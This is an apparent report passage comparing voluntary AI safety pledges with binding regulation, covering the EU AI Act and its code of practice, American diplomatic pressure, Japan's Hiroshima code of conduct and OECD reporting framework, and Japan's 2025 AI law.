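Those guidelines became the AI ethics and governance guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten members. Reuters saw a confidential draft in October 2023. Like all ASEAN policies, it was voluntary, and governments could use it when writing national rules. It advised companies to set up a risk assessment structure, train their staff in AI governance and consider cultural differences between countries, but left the specifics to companies and local regulators. Unlike the EU's law, it had no category of unacceptable uses. ASEAN sent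 the draft to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment, and its ministers expected to finalise it in January 2024.

An IBM executive welcomed the guide's close fit with the AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary American guidance that Biden later that month ordered his officials to promote abroad. The framework came out months before the pledges, and any organisation can follow it, while the pledges were promises by named companies. If an American text competed with the EU's law in Southeast Asia, it was probably the framework, because a government with no frontier AI company of its own can do more with general guidance than with promises made by foreign companies.

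### What Washington wanted in 2023

Bloomberg reported on 31 May 2023 that Biden administration officials disagreed about the EU's plans. Some at the White House and the Commerce Department supported the EU's strong measures for products such as ChatGPT. National security officials and some people at the State Department thought that aggressive regulation would put the United States at a competitive disadvantage. As a result, Bloomberg wrote, the Americans had no coherent response at that week's meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden. A National Security Council spokesman denied that officials were divided. Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, believed after his own meetings that US officials approved of the law's rules for generative AI.

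The administration was so divided in late May that it is unlikely to have agreed by 21 July on a plan to use company pledges against the EU's law. Some of the officials who negotiated the pledges may even have liked the European approach.

By the autumn the State Department had sent European officials an analysis of the draft AI Act, with line-by-line edits to some provisions, according to Bloomberg's *EU's AI policy will only benefit 'Big Tech', US warns*. The analysis focused on the Parliament's version, which had the toughest rules for generative AI. The department warned that some terms were vague, that compliance costs would favour large companies over small ones, and that jobs and investment might leave Europe. It preferred rules on how people use AI to rules on how companies develop models.

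The State Department's comments on the European draft are good evidence that it wanted a weaker law, but poor evidence that it hoped to prevent one, because officials who expect to defeat a bill have little reason to edit its clauses. Some EU member states had raised similar concerns, and one person who knew of the comments told Bloomberg that the department had offered them in a spirit of cooperation. The department also preferred rules on uses, which conflicts with the pledges, since most of them concern models. The companies had promised to test their most powerful models and guard the weights, regardless of how the models were later used. A diplomat who offered the pledges as the better alternative would have been recommending the same focus on models that the department criticised in the European draft.

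The wider pattern supports the rivalry theory somewhat better. In *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, a study for the French institute Ifri, Velliet (2026) argues that the Biden administration tried to slow and dilute European digital rules even while it sought to regulate the big platforms at home.

Outside the government, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation made the argument openly in a statement that the Washington think tank ITIF published in July 2023. They urged the administration to get its allies, "especially the European Union", to follow its lead and avoid rules they considered heavy-handed, such as the proposed EU AI Act, which they thought would hurt US businesses. Blinken and Raimondo did not take up this advice in their article that month and instead wrote of aligning with the EU.

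### The voluntary code that the EU proposed

At the same meeting in Sweden where the Americans had no common position on the EU's AI law, the US and the EU announced that they would write a voluntary code of conduct for AI. Blinken said that it would be open to "all like-minded countries", and that governments almost always take time to work out how to regulate a new technology. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, promised a draft within weeks and hoped that Canada, the UK, Japan and India would join, according to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct*.

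According to the law firm Covington (2023), the planned code would set non-binding international standards on risk audits, transparency and other matters. The EU and the United States would put it to the G7 as a joint proposal, and companies would then sign up voluntarily. Vestager said that the EU's law was "well on track" but would take time to have any effect, and that new generative AI products made it necessary to act at once.

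The Commission probably did not see voluntary commitments as a threat to its law, since it proposed such a code itself. Five months later, while negotiations on the law continued, the EU also joined the G7's Hiroshima code, and it then finished the law.

A voluntary text can relate to a law in three ways. It is a rival if governments adopt it so that they do not have to legislate, a stopgap if it covers the years before a law takes effect and then lapses, and a complement if it works alongside the law, for instance by showing companies how to comply.

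Vestager described a stopgap. The EU had used one before, when it agreed a voluntary code on online hate speech with companies in 2016 and then moved from relying on that code to binding rules, the Digital Services Act, in 2022. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) mentions this precedent. Bradford's theory also allows for a stopgap, since she expects the EU to turn to cooperation where its capacity to regulate is limited. In May 2023 the EU had no AI law in force and no AI Office to apply one.

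The White House pledges were also explicitly temporary, since the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. No such federal law followed, so the pledges stayed in place. The transatlantic code could have become a similarly lasting arrangement in other countries. For the EU, it would be a stopgap until its own law took effect, but a government in Singapore or Manila that joined the code had no reason to treat it as temporary. The EU could therefore have helped write a substitute for legislation in Asia.

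On this evidence, some American officials and lobbyists hoped voluntary pledges would rival the EU AI Act, and some undecided governments found that rivalry convenient. Rivalry was not agreed American policy in 2023, however, and the EU did not act as if it were.

### When pledges can work better than regulation

One argument for pledges, apart from diplomacy, is speed. Castro and Omaar argued that governments and companies can write and revise soft law much faster than legislation, which matters when the technology changes every few months. Europe's experience partly supports this, since ChatGPT left the EU's first draft of the AI Act out of date.

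Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) make a more formal argument in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They use game theory, the mathematical study of how people act when their results depend on what others do, to model two teams racing to dominate a market with AI. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and works *s* times as fast. The winner takes a prize that outweighs everything else, and teams that finish together share it. If a team skips precautions, a disaster wipes out its winnings with probability *p*. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy earns the most.

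Two careless teams finish *s* times as fast as two careful ones but keep the prize only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of disaster. The pair therefore does better by being careless when *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. In the paper's main examples *s* is 1.5, so this is true when the risk is below one third. Above that, both teams would gain if both were careful. But a careful team that races a careless one gets none of the prize, so teams keep copying the careless strategy until the risk passes 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%. The teams therefore face a dilemma when the risk is between one third and 78%.

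A regulator could get teams out of this situation by punishing every team that skips precautions. But if punishment takes few resources and is effective, it also deters teams when the risk is below one in three, where taking the risk is worthwhile in the model. To punish only when the risk is higher, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance, and it usually does not with a new technology.

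Han and colleagues then let the teams agree before the race starts to take precautions. The agreement holds only if both accept it. If a team agrees and then skips precautions, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A team that refuses to commit can take risks without punishment. In the simulations, teams mostly decline to commit when the risk is low, and they are careless less often in the dilemma range than with punishment alone. When punishment is less efficient, some teams commit and then cheat.

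The result supports commitments with penalties, which the White House did not obtain in 2023. No rival or regulator would have slowed down a company that broke its promise, unless the FTC decided the promise had misled consumers. In the model, a competitor can also refuse to be careful unless its rival commits too, but the seven companies made their promises to the government and the public, not to each other.

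The model also leaves out harm to the public. In it, a disaster wipes out the careless team's winnings and affects nobody else. Including public harm would shrink both the range in which carelessness is worthwhile and the harm that blanket regulation does. The omission is serious for AI that might help someone build a weapon or attack a hospital's network. Still, it seems right that a rule treating every developer as dangerous can do damage, and that an enforced promise may avoid it.

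The EU's arrangement is closer to the model in that the Commission can punish companies, but further from it in that a company that declines to sign the EU code of practice must still follow the rules.

### American pressure on the EU code of practice

The EU code of practice is voluntary, but it was always meant to complement a law, the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers that sign face less paperwork and have more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

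That spring the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code, according to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. A person who knew the letter's contents said that the Mission called the code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the whole law until it had dealt with American concerns. The code was voluntary, so Trump's officials presumably opposed it because it was tied to binding duties and fines. A year later, Trump set up a voluntary review of models in the United States that had no such ties.

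When companies began to sign the EU's AI code of practice, Kratsios called it "unfortunate" that they had to do so to get access to the European market (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*). Signing is optional, but he was right that companies had an incentive to sign, because signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

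About 26 companies initially signed the EU's AI Code of Practice, Kroet (2025) reported. The Commission's page now lists 21 that signed the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the rest of the code of "overreach" and that the first list had no Chinese companies. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the law, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

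| Company | White House commitments, 2023–24 | EU code of practice | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| IBM, Cohere | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Apple | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral (France) | No | Yes | No |

Most of the leading American developers signed both the American pledges and the European code, so they did not treat them as alternatives. Meta signed only the American pledges, twice making promises that no regulator could enforce. It declined to sign the European code, which was also voluntary but would have affected how a regulator treated it. This is consistent with the view that some companies like pledges because they carry no consequences, although Meta said it objected to the content of the European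 code.

Washington did not stop the code, and the duties for model providers took effect on schedule in August 2025. By then the administration's main complaint about European digital rules was censorship. Velliet found that more than 60% of the X posts in which American officials criticised EU regulation raised this complaint, usually about the Digital Services Act. The administration won more concessions from governments outside the EU. The UK delayed its planned AI bill and, like Japan and South Korea, signed a "technology prosperity deal" with the United States that commits it to "pro-innovation" AI policy. In 2023, Biden's officials had hoped that allies would obtain safety pledges from companies. Under the new deals, the United States asks allies to regulate lightly, so the deals rival the EU's model much more clearly than the pledges did.

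### Delay and enforcement in 2026

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, as the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025. American pressure was intense at the time, and *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, warned that this pressure might push Brussels into stronger changes. White & Case reports that legislators separated the AI amendments from a wider package on digital law and fast-tracked them, so that the postponement would take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026.

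Washington may have contributed to the delay, but the EU had its own reasons. The amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Velliet calls American influence and European priorities "hard to untangle", and notes that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, and the heads of some 50 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, had also asked for a pause. The changes suggest that the European complaints mattered more. The US Mission's letter was mainly about duties for developers of advanced models, which kept their dates, while the postponed rules are those that burden manufacturers, employers and banks across Europe.

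The same amendment made other parts of the law stricter. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes new powers for the AI Office, which now has sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and clearer rights to carry out on-site inspections. The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, although Washington had wanted the law frozen or reduced. The ban took effect on 2 December, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

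Enforcement has tested whether the EU meets Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity. In August, the Commission gained powers that include restricting a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is a small team for testing, among other tasks, the most advanced systems of companies with thousands of engineers.

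The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. The duty to publish a summary had by then applied for a year, though providers of older models had longer to comply.

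*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also reports an open letter in which researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify them. EPIC made a similar criticism of the White House pledges in 2023, but the Commission has legal powers to check what providers declare.

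### Whether the Brussels effect has reached AI

The most widely cited recent figures come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed 2,973 companies worldwide. Of those that mention the EU AI Act in their public disclosures, 47% are outside the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). American companies, mostly in information technology, are the largest non-EU group, at 35%. The foundation presents this as evidence of a Brussels effect that is visible but not yet broad.

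Only 13% of the companies have any formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those refer to the Act. That makes about 200 companies, fewer than 100 of them outside the EU. Most of the non-EU companies also have an ordinary reason to mention the Act, because it applies to any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU. A bank in New York that cites the Act may be complying only for its European customers. Showing a de facto Brussels effect would require evidence that the bank gives its American customers the same protection, which can't be determined by counting citations.

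Few governments have copied the EU AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru, which has two AI laws modeled on the EU's but may lack the capacity to enforce them. It also found similar bills in Canada and Brazil, both stalled in the legislature at the time. Norway is adopting the Act, but its close economic ties to the EU make it a special case. South Korea has passed a binding law that borrows some of the EU's vocabulary but sets far lighter penalties. The UK, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand have all preferred lighter approaches. CEPA attributes the Act's limited uptake to its complexity, its high upfront costs and many governments' belief that AI will bring more benefits than risks.

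Vietnam has passed a law that sorts AI systems by risk, although it belongs to ASEAN, whose voluntary guide had seemed to set the region on a different path from the EU. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Vietnam's First Standalone AI Law*, calls the law "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". The ASEAN guide was meant to inform national rules and did not rule out binding ones, so Vietnam has not broken with it. But the case suggests that a country can accept a voluntary text and legislate on European lines a few years later, which counts against the idea that pledges and guides permanently keep governments from adopting the EU's model.

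Scholars disagree about how much the Act will influence other countries. Before it passed, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted that it would affect AI systems around the world and inspire other legislation, but with only a limited Brussels effect. Bradford (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that the American retreat from AI governance gives Europe an opportunity to lead. Crum thinks AI differs too much from data protection for the Act to repeat the GDPR's success. Privacy law built on long-established rights, whereas nobody yet knows the full range of risks from AI, and the Act leaves much to procedures and later guidance. He expects governments, including the EU, to watch one another and copy selectively.

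Events since then favour Crum's account. At a G20 innovation summit in September 2026, American officials urged other countries to avoid the EU's approach, and Musk complained to an audience that included EU officials that new things in Europe are generally "default illegal". Yet Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Axios that the two sides often end up addressing the same concerns (*EU tech chief*). After the US midterm elections in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Under Bradford's theory, the EU would be turning to negotiation because market forces alone have not spread its rules far enough.

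The EU is now borrowing from the United States as well. It is working on its own plan for testing models before release and giving trusted partners early access, as Trump's voluntary review does. Virkkunen said the EU was discussing the subject with its G7 partners. European officials may need those discussions because the White House does not plan to publish its framework.

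## Japan's Hiroshima code as common ground between different legal systems

The G7 produced a common text on AI in 2023, when Japan chaired the group. Japanese officials worked for interoperability, meaning that countries keep different rules but accept the same evidence that a company has met them. Japan did not ask the EU to give up its planned law or the United States its company pledges.

Under interoperability, a developer could test once whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and officials in Paris and Tokyo would accept the same report. The test could still be a legal duty in Paris and a recommendation in Tokyo. If governments harmonised their rules, they would all require the test and impose the same penalty for skipping it. If they were promoting rival regulatory approaches, each would want other countries to copy its own rules.

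Officials often use the word more loosely, for rules that share a vocabulary and a list of good practices. A shared vocabulary makes it easier for a regulator to accept another country's evidence, but does not oblige it to.

The G7's digital ministers adopted the goal of "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" before the Hiroshima summit. In their *Ministerial Declaration* of 30 April 2023, they also accepted that members' policy instruments might vary. In *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Hiroki Habuka concludes that the ministers were not trying to harmonise their rules. He also points out that the members agreed to "risk-based" rules without meaning the same thing by the term. EU legislators sort AI uses into categories, from unacceptable to minimal risk, while the voluntary American framework has each organisation judge its own system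 by the likelihood and severity of harm.

### Why Japan wanted interoperability

Japan already preferred soft law. In January 2022 its economy ministry published non-binding guidelines to encourage companies to manage AI risks themselves. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* attributes this preference partly to a public that worries less than Western publics about future superhuman AI, and partly to a legal system in which precautionary rules are hard to enact. It adds that most Japanese businesses follow official guidance, although guidelines often fail to reach small firms and do nothing to stop malicious users. Japan does legislate for particular sectors. For example, it changed its safety rules to allow driverless vehicles on public roads. The cultural explanation is hard to test, and it must be incomplete, because the ruling party proposed binding rules for large models in 2024.

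Japan also had limited means of spreading its own rules. As CSIS explains, it could not set standards through market dominance, as the United States can, or promote its regulation worldwide, as the EU can. Its advantages were a fairly neutral position between the two and its place as the only Asian country in the G7. This made an agreement on core principles a realistic goal.

CSIS goes further and argues that Japan's AI strategy is more concerned with interoperability than with reducing risk at home. It notes that the chapters on AI risk in Japanese strategy documents begin with the country's "international contribution". The order of topics in a strategy paper is weak evidence of priorities, but the ruling party's reasons for its 2024 proposal also support CSIS's view.

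Japan was not neutral in its own policy. In July 2023, while European officials were lobbying Asian governments to copy the EU's law, The Japan Times reported that an official close to the discussions expected Japan's approach, due by the end of the year, to be closer to the American one than to the EU's. The government also hoped that AI would help make the country a leader in advanced chips. The newspaper suggested that a softer Japanese approach could weaken the EU's effort to make its rules a global benchmark. A voluntary G7 code suited Japan's preference because the country could meet the common standard without passing a law.

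### From the Hiroshima summit to the code

At their summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI process and discuss generative AI by the end of the year. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the leaders' suggested topics included copyright, transparency and disinformation. Ten days after the summit, the EU and the United States announced the voluntary code they planned to bring to the G7. Over the summer the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that does much of the G7's research, compiled a report on the risks and opportunities members considered most important.

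The ministers met online on 7 September. In their statement for the G7 (2023), they listed ten draft principles and called a code for developers one of the "most urgent priorities for global society". On 30 October the leaders welcomed the finished principles and the code, which by then had eleven actions. The added action covered training data, personal data and intellectual property, which in September the ministers had left for further discussion.

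The final text is less explicit about enforcement than the September draft. In September the ministers wrote that governments could apply the principles in ways ranging "from legal frameworks, to voluntary commitments", or combine the two. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the leaders removed these examples but kept the freedom to choose, writing that different jurisdictions may take "their own unique approaches".

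The code is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI. Companies, universities and public bodies may endorse it. It applies to every stage from design to use. The G7 set no computing threshold and did not define "advanced". The leaders also wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights. Taken literally, the provision on substantial risks would rule out many products, but no one is responsible for applying it.

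On 1 December the ministers made the code part of a larger framework (G7, 2023), which also contains the OECD report, joint projects, and principles for everyone who uses or supplies AI, the twelfth of which covers digital literacy and sharing information about risks. The ministers planned to recruit more governments, publish a list of organisations that committed to the code, and develop ways of monitoring them.

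### The code beside the White House commitments

Eight of the code's eleven actions correspond one to one with the eight promises that companies made at the White House in July 2023. The table lists the actions in the code's order and gives the number of each matching promise.

| Hiroshima action | White House promise | Main change in the Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development | 1. Red-teaming | Adds nuclear weapons, threats to democracy and technical documentation |
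| 2. Deal with flaws and misuse after release | 4. Rewards for reporting flaws | Adds monitoring; rewards become optional |
| 3. Publish capabilities and limits | 6. Public reports | Adds risks to human rights; reports to be kept current |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | 2. Information sharing | Adds incident reports |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | None | New |
| 6. Invest in security | 3. Protection of model weights | Adds servers, datasets and physical security; looser rule on access |
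| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | 5. Watermarks or data on origin | Covers more than audio and images, but only "where technically feasible" |
| 8. Prioritise research on risks | 7. Research on societal risks | Adds disinformation, intellectual property and environmental effects |
| 9. Build AI for global challenges | 8. AI for society's challenges | Adds the UN's development goals |
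| 10. Develop and adopt international technical standards | None | New, though promise 2 mentions shared standards |
| 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | None | New, though promise 7 mentions privacy |

Some of the matching passages are almost identical. Both texts say that testers should check whether an AI system can help with "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", and both note that such abilities can be useful for defence. Both call for insider-threat programmes as strong as those that protect a company's most valuable trade secrets. In both, a watermark should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user.

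The Hiroshima code covers more systems than the White House pledges. The July pledges on testing and reporting applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the White House changed this threshold for the second group of companies to models more powerful than the company's own best one. The Hiroshima code has no such threshold and continues to apply after release, so it also covers products already in use.

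The Hiroshima code's provisions for those systems are often weaker than the American commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits companies to setting up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report flaws in the systems it covers, or to adding AI to their existing schemes. Under the Hiroshima code, organisations are only "encouraged to consider" helping outsiders to report flaws, for example through bounties. A company that signed the White House commitments and never set up a scheme for a new frontier model therefore broke a promise, whereas a company could satisfy the Hiroshima passage by considering a scheme and deciding against it.

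The rule on model weights also became harder to check. The G7 kept "limited access" but dropped the American condition that only people whose jobs require access may have it, so an auditor would have no agreed test for whether access is limited enough.

### What the overlap can prove

The shared passages make it almost certain that the people who drafted the code had the American text, or an earlier draft of it, in front of them. Two groups working separately would be unlikely to write the same list of bounties, contests and prizes, or the same aside about the defensive value of hacking skills, though both might have thought of red-teaming and watermarks. The code also contains phrases that suit a pledge better than guidance, such as "Organizations making these commitments should also endeavor". No organisation had made any commitments under the code, so this looks like a leftover from a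 document with signatories.

The White House published the pledges in July, seven weeks before the G7 ministers published their draft principles, which is consistent with American influence. But American officials had consulted the other six G7 governments before July, and some of the wording may have come from them. The transatlantic plan for a code is also older than the pledges. The Commission then worked on the text with its G7 partners, according to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*.

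Textual overlap also can't show that anyone made concessions. Drafters often start from whatever document is available, and Japan wanted a voluntary text anyway, so it lost nothing by starting from an American one. It is even harder to tell who asked for the additions. Those on copyright and technical documentation resemble duties in the EU AI Act, and European negotiators may well have asked for them. However, the G7 leaders had put copyright and disinformation on the agenda in May, so any member could have raised them.

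Inflection AI was one of the first seven American companies to sign the White House pledges. Its statement *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised the code for building on those July commitments and making them operate "not just in the US but globally". This is useful evidence of how one company understood the code, although Inflection had an obvious interest in a global standard that it had already accepted.

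The Hiroshima code may also have influenced the EU AI Act. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reports that Members of the European Parliament who worked on the Act said the code had directly inspired some sections. The Japanese government funded the paper, and politicians tend to speak generously of joint projects when asked. Still, the Act gives the claim some support, since it directs the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when encouraging codes of practice.

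### The Friends Group

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD meeting on 2 May 2024. Its members are governments that support the principles and the code. According to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, backed it at the start.

New members soon came from outside that circle. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Vietnam joined during 2024, according to a log kept by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). Members met in Tokyo that month and agreed on an action plan for the year. Terakawa's *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process* describes the plan as a move from principles to practical implementation.

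This is a diplomatic success for Japan, given how few governments have copied the EU AI Act. But a government can join the Friends Group without passing a law, creating an agency or getting any promise from its companies. Vietnam joined in December 2024 and later passed an AI law along European lines. An interoperable text should permit this, but it also means that we can infer very little from membership about how a country will regulate.

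In the World Economic Forum article *Diverging paths to AI governance*, Callegari and Alaamer are more hopeful. They argue that countries still building their AI institutions can align with the shared principles first and regulate later, and that the process supports work on a responsible AI roadmap in Southeast Asia. Aligning first is plausible for a ministry with few staff, but they do not name a government that regulated differently because of the code.

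### The reporting framework

The G7 ministers had promised in 2023 to develop monitoring tools, and in March 2024 they asked the OECD for support. They said in the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)* that monitoring should show how effective the code was and hold organisations to account. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries that summer and opened the final version on 7 February 2025. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that advised on its design.

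Each participating organisation answers 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how it identifies risks, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers, which have no page limit. Each organisation decides whether to write about one model or the whole company.

The first 19 reports appeared in spring 2025. The total reached 24 by late November and 25 by May 2026, a gain of six filers in a year. Over roughly the same period, many more governments joined the Friends Group, presumably because joining involves less work and less exposure.

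*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 reports and draws on a survey of 110 people in the AI field and interviews with people who had designed or used the framework. Nine of the filers were Japanese, seven American, two Canadian and two German, with one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Three G7 members, the UK, France and Italy, had none, although France's Mistral had helped to design the questions. Eighteen of the filers were large organisations and three had fewer than ten employees. Although the G7 had written about developers of the most advanced systems, the filers included telecoms operators, IT contractors and Fayston Preparatory School as well as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

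Bogen and colleagues found the reports hard to compare because they differed in length, content and approach, though comparison was one of the framework's stated purposes. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight wrote as developers, six as businesses that deploy AI, and the rest combined the two or took another approach. Several marked questions as not applicable, and about a third relied heavily on links to other documents.

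They also found that answering the questions benefited companies. It made large firms coordinate departments that had been managing risk separately, and may push firms with less developed processes to improve them. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first filers, who gave various reasons for taking part. Some of those they consulted objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. The objection may be reasonable, since a crude score could reward long answers, but without some assessment a careful report earns no more credit than an evasive one.

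The OECD published its own study of 20 reports in 2025. According to an OECD text reprinted in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, the study found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test for and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI-based tools. The study relies on the organisations' own accounts, and those that volunteer to report are probably better prepared than those that don't.

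On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version, which gives model developers, application developers and deployers separate questions. This should fix one of the problems that Bogen and colleagues identified. More than 50 organisations promised to file, among them Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic and Google, which had filed before, were not on the list, and neither was Meta. The list includes many French companies, such as Capgemini, Criteo and the Paris transport operator RATP, and France chaired the G7 in 2026. Similarly, the largest group of first-round filers came from Japan, which had started the process. Companies seem to respond when their own government asks, which is also how the White House got its pledges.

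### Whether agreement on a vague text is worth much

The G7 may have agreed on the code only because it left out what its members disagreed about. When the leaders welcomed it, the European Commission called it consistent with the binding rules that the EU was negotiating. It was also consistent with American pledges and Japanese guidelines, and no member had to change its plans. Three years later, the EU and Japan both endorse the code's sentence about testing, but the EU can fine a developer that fails to test a high-risk frontier model, while Japan has no comparable penalty.

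The code's supporters also found it vague. In 2024 CSIS called its actions "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement" without more detail. *Shaping Global AI Governance* listed some of the missing details, including a definition of advanced AI, a standard format for transparency reports and a clear way to share information about incidents.

CSIS proposed making the code interoperable with the EU's rules in the strict sense. The G7 would make it detailed enough for the EU to accept, and a developer that followed it would be presumed to conform with the EU's own code of practice. The European legislators CSIS interviewed liked the idea. The G7 had about 11 months, because the EU needed a draft by February 2025. The EU's code of practice ended up as a separate text, and the OECD now warns filers that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".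 A company that reports to the OECD must still prove its compliance to the AI Office.

Shared reporting may have some value even if no regulator accepts it as proof. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* argues that voluntary disclosures can build up into evidence that is comparable, repeatable and useful to policymakers. It likens them to the standard risk disclosures of large financial institutions. The comparison makes the framework look stronger than it is, because a supervisor has powers over a bank that misstates its risks, whereas the OECD publishes what it receives. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification of the information.

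A non-binding code can also acquire some legal weight indirectly. CSIS notes that companies may refer to it in contracts and that courts may consider it when they decide whether a developer acted carelessly. A hospital buying an AI system, for instance, could make its supplier promise to follow the code and sue if the supplier did not. Because the code is vague, a judge would have to decide which measures were "appropriate".

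CAIDP belongs to the Partners' Community, a group of companies and organisations that supports the Friends Group, and it called the first company reports a meaningful step toward accountability. In June 2025 it also told the G7 leaders that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law. Both positions seem fair, because the reports can help companies learn from one another and give researchers something to study, but they can't force a company to do what it has decided not to do.

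### Japan's 2025 AI law

In 2024 Japan considered turning part of the voluntary approach into law. In February a team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed seven duties for developers of the most powerful models, including outside checks for vulnerabilities and disclosure of model specifications. CSIS observed that the duties matched what American companies had promised the White House, so Japan might have made those promises binding before the United States did. *Norms in New Technological Domains* argues that the party mainly wanted to keep Japan from being criticized for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble around the world, and not necessarily to reduce risk in Japan.

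A year later the government had changed course. According to Habuka's CSIS paper *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, a government study group recommended in February 2025 that Japan rely on existing laws for each sector and on voluntary measures by business, and rejected special rules based on a model's size. Habuka mentions the difficulty of assessing advanced models, President Trump's repeal of Biden's order, and an election in October 2024 that had cost the ruling party its majority. If foreign expectations had been a reason to regulate in early 2024, that reason had largely gone by the time the cabinet submitted its bill.

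On 28 May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law to promote the research, development and use of AI. It creates a strategic headquarters within the government, outlines the responsibilities of the government and companies, and provides for guidelines in line with international norms. The government is to analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give guidance to businesses. The law contains no new penalties.

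Japan has therefore kept the voluntary approach and given it a statutory basis. The Hiroshima principles were already part of the government's AI Guidelines for Business, published in April 2024, and the new law directs officials to keep their guidance consistent with such international texts. NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* calls it a misunderstanding to describe this system as "hands-off". Companies must still obey ordinary laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, and officials now have statutory backing when they press companies for answers.

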